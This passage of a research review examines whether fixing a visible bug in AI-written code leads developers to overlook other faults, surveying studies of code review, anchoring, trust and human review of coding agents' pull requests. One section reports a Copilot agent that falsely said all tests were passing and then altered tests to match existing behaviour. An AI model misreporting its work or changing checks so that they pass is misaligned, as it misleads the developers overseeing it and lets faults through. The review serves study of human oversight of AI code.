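Reviewers can also miss later faults when they haven't found an earlier one. GitHub and similar tools list the files in a change alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan and colleagues examined 219,476 pull requests and found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after adjusting for the files' size and other differences.

The researchers then had 106 people review a change with five files. The first and last files each had one fault, and the two files were swapped for about half of the participants. One fault was a condition that left out a case mentioned in the documentation. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people found the fault (61%), but when the file came last, only 18 of 50 did (36%). For the other fault, a missing command that let the program run on into the wrong instructions, the difference was smaller and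 could have been due to chance. People had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 pull requests. The share of files that soon needed a bug fix rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. This is weak evidence that reviewers' attention fades, because only large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and large changes may differ in other ways. The researchers also identified bug fixes partly by words such as "fix" and "error", and assumed that the previous review of the file had missed the bug.

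Reading order matters for repairs because a crash changes it. The error message sends the developer to the date line first, when their attention is freshest, and they read the other lines later. If they read those lines badly, tiredness could be the reason. The three-condition experiment accounts for this by giving everyone a bug to fix first.

Fregnan and colleagues also checked whether finding one fault made people miss the other, which makes theirs the closest test of subsequent search misses in code. They found no sign that it did. When the incomplete condition came first, 44% of those who found it also found the fault in the last file, compared with 41% of those who missed it. When the file order was reversed, the figures were 42% and 29%.

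Some reviewers' diligence could be hiding a small effect, as it could in the first section's experiment that planted an ordinary bug and a security flaw. Researchers in the X-ray and forest experiments avoided this problem by adding or removing the first target. A code experiment could do the same by giving some reviewers a version of the change with no fault in the first file.

### How code differs from an X-ray

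A radiologist who looks at the right part of an image for long enough may recognise a lesion, but the missing ownership check doesn't appear anywhere in the code. A developer finds it only by asking who should be able to see an invoice, and might think of that question while away from the screen. Eye movements and reading times are therefore less informative about code than about X-rays. An effect that lasts half a second in a search for letters also may not matter in a review that takes half an hour.

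Fixing one fault can also teach a developer about other parts of a program, because the parts depend on one another, whereas finding one T teaches a person nothing about the rest of the screen. To fix the date line, a developer may need to trace the date back to the database lookup a few lines earlier. The ownership check belongs just after that lookup. At that point, the developer has to understand that the function fetches an invoice using only the number in the web address, and may realise that anyone could type a different number. In that case, the repair would make them more likely to find the latent fault than if the code had worked from the start.

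How much developers learn about the code depends on the repair. A developer can easily fix an old date format from the error message alone. If the date were wrong because the function had fetched the wrong invoice, the developer would have to study the lookup. An experiment that used only the first kind of bug could therefore find that repairs make people read the code less well, while one that used only the second might find the opposite.

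The code review experiments also differ from a repair because Spadini and colleagues and Tufano and colleagues gave reviewers faults that someone else had found. Reading a comment takes little effort and gives no sense of achievement. If people relax because they have succeeded at something, these experiments would miss the effect. A crash is somewhere in between, since the error message shows that something is wrong but the developer still has to find the cause and fix it. Unlike a radiologist reading an X-ray, a developer who fixes a crash has also rewritten part of the function and may start to think of it as their own work.

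## What correcting a machine's output does to trust and to the errors that remain

After fixing the date crash, the developer has a function that is partly their own work but mostly written by a machine. Researchers have studied similar situations by having people correct a program's grammatical analysis of sentences, a model's forecasts or the labels on photographs. People who work from a machine's draft tend to leave some of its errors in place. The experiments have produced conflicting results on whether correcting a machine makes people trust it more or less.

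### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether repairing AI-written code makes people less likely to find a separate latent fault in it.

In the closest experiment, by Tang and colleagues, people repaired three Java programs written by Copilot, which contained 12 bugs in total. They had 20 minutes for each program. Participants who knew that Copilot had written the code fixed 58% of the bugs, and those who didn't know fixed 45%. So about half of the bugs remained, even though the whole task was to find and fix them. Participants may have noticed some bugs that they had no time to repair.

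Some of the bugs were only a line or two apart. In a zoo program, the code that creates a lion gave it feathers and the wrong conservation status. A participant who removed the feathers but overlooked the status would have behaved as the claim predicts. But there was no comparison version in which only the status was wrong. Participants also had the correct status in their written instructions, whereas the developer in the invoice example has no instruction to check who owns an invoice.

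The interviews suggest that the effect of a repair may depend on how people make it. Eleven participants said they read all the code before looking for the cause of a bug, so they would have less left to read after the repair. Others deleted most of Copilot's code and started again, which left little of it unchanged. One participant thought that Copilot gets similar blocks of code "either all correct or all incorrect". A developer who believes this can use one repair to decide how closely to read similar code, but would learn nothing about the code that handles permissions from fixing a date.

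Records of everyday programming are slight evidence against the claim. *SWE-chat* (2026) examines sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work, and the resulting commits (saved sets of changes). In 41% of cases, agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code. An automated scanner found vulnerabilities in these almost wholly agent-written commits at about 3.2 times the rate in commits that people and agents wrote together, and 3.8 times the rate in commits that people wrote alone.

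The shared commits therefore had only about 1.2 times the human rate. Mixing in human-written lines would lower the rate even if nobody checked the agent's part. But if the rates are per line, mixing alone would explain the whole difference only if agents had written less than a tenth of the shared code. People who wrote some of the code may also have caught some of the agent's mistakes.

Other possible explanations are that these people were better programmers or gave their agents less sensitive work. Much of what they wrote was probably new code rather than repairs. Users may also never have read some of the commits used for comparison, and a developer who stops reading after a repair can still catch more errors than one who doesn't read at all.

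### Errors that survive correction

Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or draft on a person's final judgment. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured it in people correcting the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence. A parser identifies each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and how the two are related. If the parser labels "help" as a verb in "you need help", a reviewer should relabel it as a noun and the object of "need".

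The reviewers were five students at MIT with two months of training, each of whom had already analysed about 800 sentences. The experiment used 360 new sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and a second reviewed it. Two others each corrected the output of a different parser, either Turbo or RBG. That produced three finished versions of every sentence, and the researchers scored both parsers against each version. The score is the percentage of words for which the parser gave the same link and relation as the finished version:

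| Finished version | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by hand | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo's output after correction | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG's output after correction | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well against the handmade version, but each scored much higher against a corrected copy of its own output. Reviewers changed Turbo's analysis of about 11 words in every 100, whereas the handmade version differed from Turbo's on 18.

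Some sentences have more than one defensible analysis, so the fifth student judged the disagreements without knowing where each answer came from. When the handmade and corrected Turbo versions disagreed about which word another word depended on, the judges preferred the handmade answer 64% of the time. They preferred it 79% of the time where a reviewer had approved an answer that only Turbo gave, but 58% where both parsers had given the same answer. The reviewers had clearly approved some errors, though some of the apparent anchoring was a choice between two reasonable answers.

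The handmade version was also a corrected draft, since a second student had reviewed the first student's work and agreed with 94.8% of it. The seven-point gap therefore includes a pull towards the first student's answers as well as towards Turbo's. The experiment is better evidence that a corrected draft keeps some of its original faults than of exactly how strongly a parser influences people.

Reviewers had to approve or correct every word. They deleted the # sign on each line to accept the existing answers, or wrote a correction after it. They also didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the draft, so confidence in machines is unlikely to explain why they kept the parser's errors. A developer who fixes the date line can move on even more easily, because nothing requires them to approve the remaining lines one by one.

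Anchoring alone doesn't support the claim about repairs, because it would also affect a developer whose invoice function worked from the start. To test the claim, Berzak and colleagues would have needed another group of reviewers who received the parser's output with its most obvious mistakes already corrected. If this group had found more of the remaining errors than reviewers who made the obvious corrections themselves, making those corrections would have caused reviewers to miss some errors.

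The results do show a problem with a common way of judging AI systems. If a company measures code quality by how little its developers change, it will count every fault they overlook as a success. Overlooked faults raised Turbo's score by nearly seven points, although Turbo itself had not improved.

### Small repairs to nearly correct code

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs to code that was correct except for one planted bug. The 917 participants were taking an introductory C programming course at the University of Auckland. Students described a task in plain words, GPT-4o-mini wrote the code, and the platform ran it against tests that the students couldn't see in advance.

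If the code failed, the student received it as it was. If it passed, the platform usually replaced it with a version containing a small bug and made sure that this version failed. The student saw the code and the failed test cases in both situations, and could either edit the code or send a new prompt. These were the responses to the first faulty program in a session:

| | Planted bug | Natural failure |
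|---|---|---|
| Students who edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Median size of their edit | 4 characters | 24 characters |
| Share of them who got the code to pass without another prompt | 92% | 63% |

The code often needed only a four-character repair. One common planted bug changed `int count = 0;` to `int count;`, so the program started counting from an unpredictable number. The fix was to restore the `= 0` and the space before it. Natural failures often came from a prompt that misdescribed the task, and fixing those could mean rewriting much of the program.

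The students' repairs were therefore narrow, but this doesn't show that they read only the parts they changed, since someone can study a whole program and then change four characters. The course had warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. Some said afterwards that the exercise had made them trace the code in their heads, which they might not have done without the warning.

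The study also doesn't show whether students missed anything. A session succeeded when the code passed the hidden tests, so a fault that those tests couldn't detect would not have appeared in the results. The programs with planted bugs probably had few other faults, because the code had passed every test before the platform altered it. Pădurean and colleagues reject a causal reading of the difference between planted and natural bugs, since the platform planted bugs only in code that had already been correct.

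The same platform could test the claim. It already generates bugs and checks what they do, so it could add a second bug that the hidden tests miss, then ask students to report anything else wrong with the code. With 917 students, the three-condition experiment would be large enough to detect a drop from 50% to 35% in the share of students who find the second bug.

About 31% of students responded to their first planted bug by writing a new prompt instead of editing the code. The AI system may then rewrite lines unrelated to the bug. *Repair as Representational Work* (Sato, 2026) analysed 18 public accounts of people repairing AI output, some of which described fixes that broke other parts of a project. One person with no programming experience rebuilt an application three times because she couldn't read the code well enough to see what had gone wrong.

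Sato then tested two current models by setting a requirement, making an unrelated request and checking whether the requirement still held. It held in all 15 trials that gave a clear result. Accidental damage may therefore be uncommon in simple cases, but a developer who repairs code by prompting should compare the new version with the old one before assuming that any of it is unchanged.

### Trust after a correction

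People often refuse to use a formula that forecasts better than they do, especially once they have seen it make a mistake. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people are much more willing to use such a formula if they can change its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 school students had ranked in a maths test, either on their own or with a statistical model. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by an average of 17.5 percentile points.

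When people couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 points, and to 73% when they could overrule half of the forecasts. Even a little control raised the share in another experiment, where 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, 68% when they could adjust each one by only two points, and 71% when they could adjust it by ten.

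Another experiment measured what people thought after using the model. All 818 participants had to use it for ten forecasts, but only half could adjust the results. Those who could were more satisfied with the process. They also lost less confidence in it after learning how large the errors had been, even though their forecasts had been slightly less accurate. For the next ten forecasts, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who hadn't been able to adjust it.

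In this last result, people who had changed a machine's output became readier to accept it unchanged. But they had made their adjustments without knowing which forecasts were wrong, so the result doesn't show what happens after people repair a visible fault. Accepting the model's forecasts was also sensible, because in the second round people who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5 points on average, compared with 18.2 for people who used the model alone.

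Correcting a system's visible mistakes lowered people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people 90 photographs on which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. The system had made mistakes in 18 of them, such as missing a face or marking an object. Everyone judged whether the system was right about each photograph, but only about half also corrected its mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones.

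The people who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate. This happened even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the experiment, and even though the researchers had told them it would learn from their corrections. The effect was modest, accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake makes it more memorable, or that people resent the extra work.

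This experiment isolates the act of correcting unusually well because both groups looked for the same mistakes, but only one had to fix them. If fixing a fault generally increased trust in the system that made it, the effect should have appeared here. The experiment provides much weaker evidence about missed faults. Most people can recognise a face at once, and the researchers excluded only four of the original 157 participants for identifying too few of the right or wrong results. A difference between the groups in how many mistakes they missed would therefore have been hard to detect.

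*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested the idea that correcting an AI system would teach people when to rely on it. Its 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a system that was right 80% of the time and highlighted the words that had influenced its advice. Between two sets of ten reviews, most participants did a debugging exercise on eight others. They corrected the highlighting, said whether the advice was right and learned how well they had done. A control group judged the same eight reviews without corrections or feedback.

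The exercise didn't help. These are the averages for people who did it:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that were correct | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the system's advice when it was right and they had been wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the system was wrong | 64% | 61% |

They followed good advice less often and were no better at resisting bad advice. Yet their trust scores on a questionnaire fell only slightly, and the drop was not statistically significant. The questionnaire alone would not have revealed the change in behavior.

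The debugging exercise may not have caused the decline. Changes in reliance did not differ significantly between the people who did it and the control group, and the sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so some participants may just have been tired. The exercise also made the system look worse than it was, because the system gave wrong advice on four of the eight practice reviews but on only two in ten of the others. Participants who took the practice reviews as typical had good reason to rely on the system less.

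The first crash a developer sees can mislead in the same way. If the old date format is peculiar to the company's database, the crash may lead the developer to think all of the AI system's code is unreliable.

### Feeling that the code is one's own

Repairing something may also change how people feel about the finished product, whatever they think of the machine. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) found in *The IKEA Effect* that people overvalue things they have made. In one experiment, 52 students either assembled a plain IKEA storage box or inspected one that was already assembled. Those who built their box offered an average of 78 cents for it, 63% more than the 48 cents offered by those who only inspected one.

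Amateurs also offered 23 cents for paper animals they had folded themselves, while other people would pay only 5 cents for them. The amateurs' offers were close to the 27 cents that other people would pay for animals folded by experts. Another group of 14 students expected their peers to bid about as much as they had, so they seem to have believed their work was good, rather than just being fond of it.

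People who built a Lego set and left it intact offered about twice as much for it as for another person's set. When they took it apart again, the difference was no longer statistically clear. If the effect depends on a finished result, a repair that ends with passing tests should raise a developer's opinion of the code more than one that fails. But these people had built the whole object, while a developer fixing AI-generated code repairs only part of it, and their higher offers don't show that they believed the object had no faults.

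Programmers also feel much less ownership of code that AI helped write. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), participants who used ChatGPT considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% for those who could use Google but not AI. Of the 29 people in the ChatGPT group, 11 would have named ChatGPT as the main author or a co-author.

*Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports that people also loved their creative work less when AI had helped them make it. This could be partly because AI assistance often reduces the effort involved, and people may value a thing less when it took less effort.

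Those comparisons show that people start with a weaker sense of ownership, but not how much a repair adds to it. Other evidence suggests that hands-on work can strengthen it. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier research in which writers felt more ownership of a text when they worked AI suggestions into it by hand than when the system inserted them automatically. People also felt more ownership of stories when they had written longer prompts.

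Effort didn't always have this effect in *Who Shaped What?* (2026), where people edited images with AI. One participant felt that edits needing repeated correction reflected more of their own contribution, because they had to think about how to get the result they wanted. Another went back and forth with the AI over a road, became frustrated and accepted a version they hadn't wanted, and still thought of the road as mainly the AI's work. Fixing the date crash is more like the first participant's experience, because the developer knows what the page should display and can see when it does.

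It isn't clear that ownership would make the developer read less. Developers who regard the function as their own may check it again because they would be embarrassed if a colleague found a fault in it. If they feel responsible only for the date line, they may leave the rest to the AI system or the next reviewer.

### How far the findings fit together

The experiments measured different things, which accounts for some of their disagreements:

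| Study | What people did | Their attitude afterwards | Accuracy of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berzak and colleagues | Corrected a parser's analysis word by word | Not measured | Lower quality than the handmade version |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Adjusted forecasts before learning how wrong they were | More satisfied with the process and more confident in the model | Slightly worse than the model's own forecasts |
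| Honeycutt and colleagues | Corrected mistakes they could see | Less trust and a lower estimate of accuracy | Not compared |
| He and colleagues | Corrected the system's highlighting, then judged new reviews | No significant change in trust | Fell from 67% to 63% |

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked people in the forecasting experiment about the model itself. People who had adjusted its forecasts had more confidence in the model than in their own forecasts, while people who hadn't been able to adjust them had less. The idea that correcting a machine makes people think less of the machine but more of its product doesn't explain this result, though it would reconcile the lower trust in the face experiment with the greater satisfaction in the forecasting one.

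Task difficulty may explain this. Predicting a stranger's maths ranking is hard, and people who try it may come to appreciate the model. Finding a face in a photograph is easy, so each mistake looks foolish, and having to fix it makes that more noticeable. Participants in Tang and colleagues' experiment similarly called bugs like the lion with feathers "ridiculous". If this is right, a developer would lose trust after fixing a silly mistake but might gain some after fixing a bug that took an hour to understand. Researchers could test this by giving people the same function with either an easy or a difficult visible fault.

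The timing of feedback may also matter. People in the forecasting experiment learned their average error only after finishing ten forecasts, whereas those in the other two experiments dealt with mistakes one at a time. A crash is a single, obvious mistake, so the developer's trust in the AI system seems more likely to fall than to rise. Trust might recover after many drafts that seemed to need only small repairs.

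Lower trust may not help the developer find the missing ownership check. Reviewers who had no reason to think a machine had produced the draft still missed the parser's errors, despite checking carefully, word by word. The people who debugged the hotel review system became less willing to follow it but no better at spotting its mistakes.

A repair could make anchoring worse if the developer treats the surrounding code as correct while working on the faulty line. Assuming that the database lookup above the date line is right makes the date line easier to repair, but the developer may forget that this was only an assumption. Reviewers who started from GPT-4's comments stayed near the lines it had flagged, and an error message could narrow attention in a similar way. Rewriting the whole function would reduce the original draft's influence, but it would take longer and could introduce new faults.

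The developer may also come to trust the AI system less but the repaired function more, and a single question about trust would mix up these two opinions. Suppose they thought at first that 20% of the system's functions contained a latent fault. After the crash, they might raise this estimate to 30% for the next function it writes but lower it to 10% for the invoice function, because they have repaired and tested it. As the example of 1,000 AI-written changes showed, a repair and a weak test don't justify the lower figure. Researchers who asked only about the AI system would record a loss of trust, even though the developer was about to stop reading the invoice function. They would need to ask about the next function and the invoice function separately, then check whether the answers predict who finds the missing ownership check.

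## Human review of software written by agents

The people in the last section corrected a machine's output themselves, but a developer who works with a coding agent can ask the agent to make the correction. For example, the developer might comment on a line that handles dates, saying that the function crashes on old invoices. The agent edits the line, adds a test, reruns the existing tests and replies that it has fixed the problem. The developer then sees a resolved comment and a list of passing tests.

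A reviewer who leaves the repair to an agent learns less about the code than one who makes it by hand. Tracing the crash through the function might have led them to the missing ownership check, but the agent does the tracing. The agent may also have edited other lines, so the reviewer can't assume those are unchanged. But a reviewer who has only written a comment has little reason to think of the function as their own work. To measure the combined effect, the three-condition experiment would need another group, in which reviewers find the fault and leave the repair to an agent.

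### What a resolved comment shows

Closing a comment, editing the code and removing the fault are separate events. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that neither of the first two is evidence of the third. In Alenezi's example, a function should reject zero and negative quantities, and a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. GitHub marks a comment as outdated when the line beneath it changes, so the comment's status stays the same through everything that follows:

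| Version | Change to the code | Comment | Reviewer's example (−3) | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone reformats the line | Outdated | Still accepted | Present |
| 2 | The function rejects negative numbers but not zero | Outdated | Rejected | Partly fixed |
| 3 | A helper function rejects both | Outdated | Rejected | Gone |
| 4 | An edit to the helper lets zero through again | Outdated | Rejected | Back |

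Alenezi then built 12 small Python programs with a fault in each, scripted 441 editing histories, and ran a hidden set of checks after every edit to see whether the fault remained. When it did, a rule that counted a comment as resolved once its line had changed was wrong 73% of the time. Rerunning the reviewer's example after each edit reduced this error rate to 37%, and adding two more tests reduced it to 11%. When the same three tests were no longer run once they had passed, the error rate was 30%, because later edits brought some faults back.

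These percentages depend on the mix of edits that Alenezi chose, so they don't estimate how often resolved comments on GitHub hide a fault. But a single example would also be a weak test of the invoice function, because a test with the date 31/01/2026 passes even if the repaired line misreads American dates.

Some companies judge AI reviewers by the share of their comments that developers resolve. Alenezi cites one deployment where this share was 73.8%. That means developers dealt with most of the comments in some way, but it doesn't measure how many faults they removed.

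An agent's account of its repair may be wrong. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) describes a developer who asked GitHub's Copilot agent to convert a set of interface tests. When the automated checks failed, Copilot said it had resolved the issue and all tests were passing, but the checks failed again. After further attempts, it changed the tests to match what the software already did. The developer then accepted the work with two other checks still failing. Editing the tests was part of this job, but in a repair the same step could make a failing test pass without fixing the fault.

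Even when an agent resolves every review comment correctly, the comments cover only the faults that somebody noticed. Nobody commented on the missing ownership check, so a reviewer who works through the open comments won't find it.

### How often people review agents' pull requests

Cynthia and colleagues also looked for review comments on 6,819 agent-written pull requests that developers had accepted, using data up to August 2025. Only 1,501 (22%) had any. This count includes comments by bots, so the share with a comment from a person was probably lower. However, a reviewer can read a change and approve it without commenting on any line.

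Developers made no edits to about three quarters of the accepted changes. Contributors outside a project's core group merged 19% of their agents' pull requests without running any automated checks, compared with 11% for core developers.

It is hard to tell whether 22% is low without knowing the rate for human-written changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compares review rates for pull requests by agents and humans. Of 33,596 pull requests by agents, 61% had no recorded review. But in the repositories that also had human-written pull requests in the data, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than human ones to be reviewed.

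AI systems wrote many of those reviews. By Duma and colleagues' counts, a person took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human ones, so the difference almost disappears. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human work. Excluding these and similar commands to other tools, the pull requests that people reviewed averaged 1.4 human comments if an agent had written the code and 2.4 if a person had. Both averages include remarks such as "thanks".

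Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found a difference in the other direction. In 278,790 conversations attached to particular lines of code in 300 projects, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments over agents' code than over human code.

Two sources from earlier sections also report figures. *Merged, Not Measured* compared pull requests by agents and humans in five repositories, and Agarwal and colleagues examined a large set of public projects before building their theory of code review.

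| Source | Measure | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | A person or an AI system reviewed it | 71% | 65% |
| Duma and colleagues | A person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Another account reviewed it or commented | 89% | 95% |
| *Merged, Not Measured* | Someone other than the author approved it | 35% | 53% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Only the developer who wrote it or invoked the agent examined it | 40% | 22% |

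Findings on merge times and outcomes are also inconsistent. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers merged agents' changes several times faster than human ones. In the five repositories studied in *Merged, Not Measured*, developers merged 41% of agents' pull requests and 80% of human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind and found that most differences between them were too small to matter in practice.

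### Why the studies disagree

This is partly because developers use different agents in different ways. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) checked 364 merged pull requests for a round of feedback or an edit by a reviewer. It found at least one of these in 29 of Copilot's 49 pull requests and 25 of Devin's 107, but in only one of the 167 by OpenAI's Codex. A sample that is mostly Codex will therefore make human involvement look rare. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Codex wrote 64% of the agents' pull requests. Developers may still have read Codex's work before opening the pull requests, which would leave no trace in the review record.

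Projects also differ in how often people review agents' work. In the repositories Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, a person helped review 30% of the agents' pull requests. By the same counts, the figure for all the other repositories was 10%. Some projects also let people merge their own work. In one repository from *Merged, Not Measured*, someone other than the author approved 17 of 162 human pull requests, yet 152 were merged, mostly by their authors. Agents' work received more independent approval there, with 72 approvals for 169 pull requests.

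Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, found further signs of the project's influence. They could predict well whether developers would accept a pull request from what is visible when it is opened, but could predict only modestly how many comments it would draw and how long it would take to merge. They suggest that the remaining variation in comments and merge time depends largely on who is available to review and how the team works.

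The remaining differences come from how researchers filter and count. In the repository of crewAI, an agent framework, a maintainer's account posted a comment on 220 of the 283 pull requests from agents, saying that a crew of AI agents had done the review. In 162 cases this was the only comment from anyone but the author, and a filter that removes only accounts labelled as bots would count it as human review. Zhong and colleagues included only changes that had drawn a comment on a line, so their 11.8% doesn't cover changes that people approved without one.

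In Agarwal and colleagues' study, agents' pull requests receive more independent review than human ones if the developer who asked the agent for the change counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. For the invoice function, counting the developer as the author seems better, because the developer may have forgotten about permissions when writing the request.

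The figures also depend on when the data was collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual rate for human pull requests. Several of the less favourable figures, including the 22% from Cynthia and colleagues, come from the earlier period.

### What a lack of comments means

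A pull request may have no comments because the reviewer trusted the agent, because nobody read it, or because the change was trivial, such as a spelling correction. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study in which the median pull request had no inline comments, whether an agent or a person had written it.

Following the same reviewers over time removes some of this ambiguity. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by agents in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell from 1.01 in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. In the same repositories, the approval rate for human-written changes fell, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything.

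Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than a justified increase in trust, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But reviewers usually have to explain what is wrong when they ask for changes and can approve without commenting, so more approvals would bring fewer comments even if people read just as closely. Reviewers whose approval rates stayed the same wrote about as many comments as before, which is what one would expect if the code had improved, and all the agents had received updates during the period. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and accept that they can't rule out an improvement.

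Yu and colleagues' results can also be reconciled with the growth in review that Agarwal and colleagues found. The period they studied ended at about the time the share of unreviewed changes began to fall. Since then, teams may have started to review more of their agents' pull requests, while each experienced reviewer writes less about each one.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026 and found that they were producing more code with fewer human comments per line. The rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of agents. Comments per line can fall even when reviewers work as hard as before. For example, a team that writes the same number of comments on three times as much code has cut its rate by two thirds. Each line still receives less discussion.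 Some developers also say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The content of review comments may be more informative than their number. Farrag searched 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests for the names of existing functions and files that the change had not touched, and found them in 6.5%. A reviewer might write, for example, "Use the ownership check from the orders page," which shows that they were thinking about how the new code fits the rest of the program. The method misses many such comments, and Farrag found no clear difference between agents' and humans' pull requests.

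None of these studies planted faults or counted the ones reviewers missed, so they can't show how well reviewers read the code. They also don't compare the code an agent edited in response to a comment with the code it left alone, which is necessary to test the claim about repairs.

### When an agent repairs code repeatedly

An agent can make ten repairs in the time a person takes to make one, and each is another chance to break something. An earlier example assumed that 5% of repairs introduce a latent fault. At that rate, the chance that at least one of five repairs does so is

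1 − (1 − 0.05)⁵ = 23%

and after ten repairs it is 40%. If the reviewer checks only that the latest comment is resolved, these faults stay in the code.

In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) repeatedly asked a model to improve code, using four styles of prompt, and analysed 400 samples from 40 rounds. Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds, or about 6.6% per round if the growth was steady.

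The model in the experiment was improving code in general, not repairing a fault that someone had pointed out. This difference matters because a vague request to improve working code gives a model more freedom to add features, and every addition can bring a new weakness. The result also comes from a model well over a year old.

On the BOBA benchmark, newer models still broke things when they edited code repeatedly. The security evidence is less direct. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a newer agent often reproduced the vulnerabilities that an earlier agent had created while clearing errors. Neither result shows whether vulnerabilities still build up from round to round as they did in 2025. To find out, researchers would have to attack the same program after each repair and include a version that receives no repairs.

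### Whether AI reviewers can cover what people skip

A second AI system could read the code the reviewer has skipped. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), review agents examined 1,000 old pull requests from 98 open-source projects. Each had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the merge and missed the rest, which were found afterwards.

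Claude Opus 5's first five comments identified the bug in 71.9% of cases, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model five months earlier. Each Opus 5 review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes. Opus 5 found 80% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64% of those they missed.

The 64% is the better guide to whether an AI system can make up for a careless human. Suppose that reviewers normally catch half of all bugs, but only 35% after a repair, and that the AI system catches 64% of whatever they miss. Together they would normally catch

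0.50 + 0.50 × 0.64 = 82%

and after a repair

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.64 = 77%

The AI reviewer would reduce a loss of 15 percentage points to about five, assuming that it finds the additional bugs people miss after a repair as easily as the others, and that people don't read less because they know it is checking. In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, however, developers who started from GPT-4's comments tended to stay near the lines it had flagged.

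The benchmark includes only bugs that someone eventually found, so the 64% may be too high for faults that stay hidden for years. It also doesn't measure how many of the other comments were false alarms, which a person would have to read and dismiss.

The odds that a review agent found a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required wider knowledge of the project. Performance also fell by up to 25.5% in two large private repositories, where fewer of the bugs were visible in the changed lines. The invoice function's bug may be of the harder kind. An AI reviewer can see that the function has no ownership check, but it may have to guess whether the company wants one, since some companies let every employee see every invoice.

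Review agents were also worse at finding bugs in pull requests that fixed other bugs. The odds of detection were about half those for new features, after adjusting for size and several other differences. An agent that would otherwise catch 72% of bugs would catch about 57% in a bug fix. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent may focus on whether the fix works and look less closely for new problems, which would be a machine version of the effect this report asks about. They didn't test this explanation, and code that has needed a fix may be harder to review. Human reviewers of Chromium OS, by contrast, were more likely to catch security faults in bug fixes than in other changes.

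The second benchmark is closer to the situation after a repair, when all the tests pass. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) collected 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a web framework. All of them passed the original tests, but the researchers' final labels classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every change at three levels of effort, and could run code and write their own tests.

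| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort | Correct changes rejected at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting accepted almost half of the wrong changes. If one change in six is wrong, as the stricter tests suggest for Django, a review by Opus 5.5 at high effort would lower the share of accepted changes that are wrong from 17% to 9%. Repeating a review may not help much, because the verdict stayed the same in all 20 repeats.

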